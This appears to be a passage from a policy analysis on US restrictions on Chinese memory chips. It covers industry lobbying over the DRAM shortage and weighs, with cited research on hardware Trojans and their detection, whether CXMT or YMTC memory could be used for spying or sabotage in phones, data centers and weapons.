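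SEMI says its members are already expanding as fast as they can. It expects memory makers to spend $52 billion in 2026 on equipment for factories that use 300-millimeter wafers, the standard large size. That is 29 percent more than in 2025, and about $37 billion of it is for DRAM. SEMI expects spending to reach $57 billion in 2027.

The suppliers profit from the shortage, so they have a commercial interest in this position. To help fund expansion, SEMI also asks the administration to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, beyond 2026 and widen it to more of the industry. SEMI (2026) and 23 of its members had already pressed Congress for a multiyear extension in May.

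High prices already give suppliers a strong reason to expand, which weakens the case for more tax credits. DRAM revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter, while SEMI expects spending on DRAM equipment to rise by only 29 percent in 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and suppliers must finish building a factory before they can fill it with equipment. Still, they do not appear to lack the money to expand.

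High prices also give each supplier a reason not to expand too much, since new output would lower those prices. Akhter, who wants to protect these companies, says their reluctance to overbuild contributed to the shortage and notes that they fixed prices in the 2000s. The government should not assume that the suppliers will build as much as buyers need if left alone, though the earlier price fixing is not evidence that they are colluding now.

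A tax credit would be most useful if it led suppliers to build factories that they would otherwise build in another country or not at all. Some of SEMI's other requests seem easier to justify, such as faster environmental permits for factories and quicker approval of medical devices that use newer, more available memory, which is close to what the NCTA and the other buyers' associations want. SEMI also suggests temporary tax credits for people who buy electronics. These would make laptops more affordable, but they would not increase the supply of memory and could push its price up further.

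Akhter also proposes helping allied suppliers expand through investment incentives, faster permits and long-term purchase commitments. None of this would bring much relief before 2028. In a July letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, told Lutnick that the administration's approach could raise prices and speed up the adoption of Chinese memory. A ban could stop American companies from turning to CXMT in the meantime, but manufacturers and their customers would bear the cost of waiting for allied supply.

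## Whether a memory chip can be used to spy on or disable a device

There appears to be no public evidence that CXMT or YMTC has tampered with a memory chip. In principle, a maliciously designed DRAM chip could corrupt data or stop working at a chosen moment, but it could not send data anywhere without help from other parts of the device. Spying through a storage drive is more plausible, because a drive runs its own software.

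### What officials and lawmakers claim

Sobolik makes the fullest claim, writing that memory chips in government systems are "not passive devices" because they receive updates to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a piece of hardware. He argues that a foreign adversary could manipulate the firmware and use compromised chips to steal data or possibly sabotage American infrastructure in a crisis. He does not name a case in which this has happened.

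The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, warned of possible "backdoors buried in the silicon itself" in its comment on the Section 5949 rule. It based this on a warning from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which the FAR Council also cited. That warning covers chips from foreign adversaries in general. The foundation added that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help its intelligence services. This is a good reason to doubt that CXMT could refuse such an order, but it does not show that CXMT has received one.

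The CSIS article *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* makes a similarly broad claim, that Chinese actors can hide vulnerabilities in components and "remotely activate them without warning." *美의회, CXMT 국가안보 조사 추진⋯"국가안보 시한폭탄"* (황, 2026) summarizes a New York Post report that US officials worry about Chinese memory in phones and PCs. They fear the chips could reach military supply chains and help a foreign government spy or launch cyberattacks in a crisis.

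In a July 2026 letter to Tim Cook, seven senators asked what data Chinese memory, or the suppliers' staff, would be able to collect (Office of Senator Schumer, 2026). The staff may be the more realistic concern, because CXMT's engineers could learn about unreleased Apple products during qualification without altering any chips.

In their 2022 letter about YMTC, Rubio and three other senators also warned of "significant privacy and security vulnerabilities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan group of lawmakers seeks to review Apple plan*. They asked the Director of National Intelligence for a public analysis of the risks, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rubio Urge DNI to Review Risk Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Presents* (2022). No such analysis appears to have been published.

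The best-known allegation of Chinese hardware tampering involved server motherboards, not memory. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on motherboards used by companies including Apple and Amazon. Both companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because governments may keep such evidence secret and CXMT has sold so little outside China that few foreign laboratories have had reason to examine its chips closely.

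### What a DRAM chip can do

A DRAM chip is a grid of tiny cells that each store a 1 or a 0 as electric charge. When the processor sends an address, the chip either stores data there or returns the data already there. The chip has no network connection, and a conventional DRAM chip has no firmware that needs regular updates. Sobolik's argument about firmware therefore applies much better to storage drives than to the DRAM that Apple wants to buy.

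Tim Culpan, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times that neither DRAM nor flash can "process or send anything" and that memory "is not a cybersecurity attack vector." The second claim is too strong. A processor generally acts on whatever data the memory returns, so a chip that can't send anything could still do harm by returning the wrong data.

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip a hardware Trojan. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) distinguishes functional Trojans, which add or remove circuitry, from parametric ones, which weaken existing parts so that the chip fails under heavy use. A Trojan can also stay inactive until it is triggered by a rare event, such as a particular input or a counter reaching a set value, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022).

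Sabotage is the simplest attack. A chip that stopped working or returned random errors would probably crash the device. Changing one chosen piece of data, such as a bank balance, would be much harder. The operating system controls where data is stored, and a laptop usually spreads each piece over several chips, so it is hard to work out what the data means from the contents of a single chip.

Spying would require more steps. The chip would have to pick out valuable data and put it where the attacker's software could read it. That software, or another component, would then have to send the data over a network. An attacker who already has software on the machine may have easier ways to steal data, so altered DRAM would mainly help them get past the barriers between programs. "Remote activation" has a similar limit, because any signal would have to reach the memory through the rest of the computer.

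### Memory modules and storage drives

The risk also depends on what else comes with the memory.

| Product | Other components | Runs its own software? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare DRAM chip | None | No | CXMT mobile DRAM for iPhones sold in China |
| Memory module | A power chip and a small chip with configuration data; server modules also have a chip that relays commands | Little or none | Corsair modules with CXMT chips |
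| Solid-state drive | A controller, and sometimes DRAM | Yes | Branded drives with YMTC flash |

The controller in a solid-state drive handles everything the computer saves, and the controller's maker can change its firmware after the sale. Attackers have rewritten drive firmware before. In 2015, the security company Kaspersky described spying software that could do this to hard drives from more than a dozen brands, and the attackers did not need to be the manufacturers.

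YMTC's flash can be used with a controller and firmware from another company. In that case, YMTC's chips only store and return data, much as DRAM does. For a buyer worried about spying, who makes the controller therefore matters more than who makes the flash.

US companies are mostly considering lower-risk products, such as the CXMT DRAM that Apple is testing and HP already ships. The Next Web's *US senators warn Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips* (2026) reports that Apple's lobbying also covers YMTC. The iPhone part is likely LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM, according to ChinaTalk.

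Products with YMTC flash deserve more scrutiny. Shilov reports that Corsair and some other brands have used CXMT's DRAM and YMTC's flash in their modules and drives for some time. He originally named Patriot Memory too, but the company said none of its models contain CXMT chips.

### Research on altered memory

Researchers have shown that hidden changes to memory could work in principle, but the published evidence is far from showing that a DRAM chip can spy on a real computer. The 2023 survey *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* cites papers on altered system memory and on attacks through the memory of AI accelerators.

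*TrappeD*, a 2020 preprint from Pennsylvania State University by Nagarajan, De and colleagues, describes a Trojan for DRAM in detail. The researchers simulated its circuits and tested the attack on an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, but did not build a chip.

The Trojan designed by Nagarajan and colleagues stays dormant until the computer has used one particular memory address about 1,800 times, which ordinary factory tests are unlikely to do. The trigger circuit would cover about 43 square micrometers, or roughly one two-millionth of a typical memory chip's area. The researchers conclude that neither optical inspection nor measurements of the chip's power use would reveal it. But their calculation covers only the trigger, not the circuitry that does the damage, and nobody tried to find the Trojan in a real chip.

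Once active, the simulated Trojan could do two things:

- **Destroy data.** Changing a control voltage made cells lose their charge too soon. The failure rate was 4.8 percent with a smaller change and 43.6 percent with a larger one.
- **Copy data.** In the emulator, a secret number moved to a part of memory that the attacker could read.

The copying demonstration required an altered processor as well as altered DRAM, because the researchers put the trigger in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. CXMT does not make the processors in iPhones or HP laptops. The attacker also had to control software on the machine, and the demonstration did not include sending the number over a network. One version of the copying method would corrupt other data nearby, which might crash the computer or expose the attack.

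The peer-reviewed work behind this design supports a similar conclusion. The trigger comes from a 2019 conference paper on newer types of memory. A 2018 conference paper proposed a Trojan for SRAM, another kind of fast memory, but Nagarajan and colleagues doubt it is practical because an attacker would have to attach wiring to very tightly packed cells. The strongest physical demonstration was a working processor chip with a tiny hidden trigger, built by a University of Michigan team in 2016.

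### What inspection and testing can catch

Qualification testing would catch an unreliable chip but would probably miss a Trojan triggered by a rare event, because testers cannot try every possible sequence of inputs.

Inspecting the circuitry directly works better, but it requires taking the chip apart and knowing what should be there. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) compared microscope images of four types of chip with the original design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. All three misses were in the chip with the smallest features, and CXMT's most advanced DRAM has even smaller ones. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines changes that may be harder to see than the ones in that test.

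A bigger problem for buyers of CXMT's memory is that they have no trusted design to compare it with. Research on Trojans often assumes that an honest company designs a chip and a dishonest factory alters it. CXMT both designs and makes its chips, so a malicious feature could be in the original design. Inspectors would then have to work out the purpose of every suspicious circuit.

Random sampling can also miss a Trojan that is in only a small share of chips. Suppose 1 percent of the chips in a large shipment contain a Trojan, and a laboratory takes apart 300 chips chosen at random. If the laboratory always recognizes the Trojan, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in 10,000 contains a Trojan, the chance falls to 3 percent. Sampling therefore works best when tampering is widespread. But if every chip has the same hidden feature, the laboratory cannot find it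 by looking for differences between chips.

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, used simulations and specially made test chips to show that built-in checks can detect many kinds of Trojan while a chip is running. But the chip's designer has to add these checks, so they are more useful to an honest designer who distrusts a factory than to a laptop maker who distrusts CXMT.

Error-correcting memory, common in servers, stores extra bits that let the computer detect and often repair small errors, so it would catch much random corruption. But Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a Trojan could alter the extra bits to match the false data. They propose keeping those bits in a separate, trusted memory.

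### What memory encryption can catch

Memory encryption is probably the best technical protection against spying. Some processors, especially in servers, can scramble data before sending it to the DRAM, with the key kept inside the processor. The memory chip then holds only scrambled data, which would be of little use to an attacker who copied it.

Encryption cannot stop a chip from failing or destroying data. It also leaves the pattern of memory use visible, which can reveal something about what the computer is doing. A malicious chip might also be able to return an old value in place of a new one, unless the processor checks that the data are unchanged and up to date.

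Other components can also undermine the protection. In 2024, researchers at KU Leuven and other European universities defeated a security feature of some AMD server processors by changing the configuration data on a memory module, without having to alter the DRAM chips. AMD issued a fix, but the attack shows why buyers should check the whole module, not just who made the DRAM.

### China's 2023 restriction on Micron

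China has made much the same accusation against Micron, an American memory maker, also without publishing evidence. On 21 May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks in Micron's products. It warned operators of critical infrastructure not to buy them, according to Fortune (2023).

The South China Morning Post reported that the review had begun about seven weeks earlier and was the first of a foreign chip company. The regulator did not say what the security problem was, according to Fox Business' *China slaps restrictions on US company over 'national security' risks*. Culpan notes that the announcement was three short paragraphs long.

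He was skeptical because memory plays a passive role, and argued that any weakness would more likely be in a processor or a networking chip. He did not treat the lack of evidence as proof that the claim was false, since governments have reasons to protect their intelligence methods. For the same reason, a lack of evidence for US claims about CXMT should not be treated as proof that they are false.

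Akhter writes that many people saw the restriction as retaliation for US export controls. Washington had recently limited China's access to advanced chips and blacklisted YMTC, one of Micron's rivals, according to an AFP report in Space War. Senator Schumer wrote in a May 2023 letter that Beijing was probably trying to help CXMT gain market share.

DRAM chips from Micron and CXMT work in the same way, so it is hard to argue that only one company's chips could be used for spying. The stronger US argument is about the Chinese government's power over companies, although Beijing could make a similar argument about American companies and US intelligence agencies.

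Culpan writes that if Micron's chips were truly dangerous, China would be justified in ordering their removal from existing systems. The announcement he describes told operators only to stop buying them. Section 5949 would similarly let US agencies keep equipment they already have. This suggests that neither government sees an emergency, but it does not prove that either thinks the risk is small, because replacing old equipment is expensive.

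### Phones, data centers and weapons

For a consumer phone, the main worry is the theft of personal data. A malicious DRAM chip seems a poor way to steal it, because the attacker would also need software on the phone and would have easier options. Using Chinese chips only in phones sold in China would further reduce the risk to Americans, as even Akhter seems to accept.

A data center is a more attractive target than a phone. Its servers hold many customers' data and are always connected to a network. Cloud companies also rent computing power to outsiders, so an attacker might be able to run software on the right machine just by paying. If thousands of servers had the same faulty memory, they might also fail at the same time. But cloud companies are better able than phone owners to use encryption, monitor network traffic and keep spare machines.

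The risk is most serious in weapons because sabotage only has to make a missile or drone fail at the wrong time, which does not require sending any data out. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a single F-35 fighter contains tens of thousands of chips, and drones and satellite communications use DRAM.

Such an attack would still be difficult. A company that sells standard chips through distributors usually does not know which ones will end up in a weapon, so it might have to alter many of them. That would increase the chance of discovery, which could destroy CXMT's business abroad. The attacker would also need a trigger that worked inside a system with few outside connections. A government preparing for war might accept these risks, but a company trying to win Apple's business would have strong reasons not to.

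CXMT argues in court that its chips are standard civilian parts, while the foundation says the company advertises its products in China as "military-grade". Neither point helps much in judging the risk of sabotage, because either kind of chip could be made with or without a Trojan.

Keeping Chinese memory out of weapons is also relatively cheap. Many military systems do not need the newest memory, and Micron makes older types at its plant in Manassas, Virginia, according to the Potomac Institute's *Don't Forget About Memory*. Even a small chance of sabotage seems enough to justify banning Chinese memory from weapons, but a ban covering ordinary phones and laptops would need a stronger reason than the risk of tampering.
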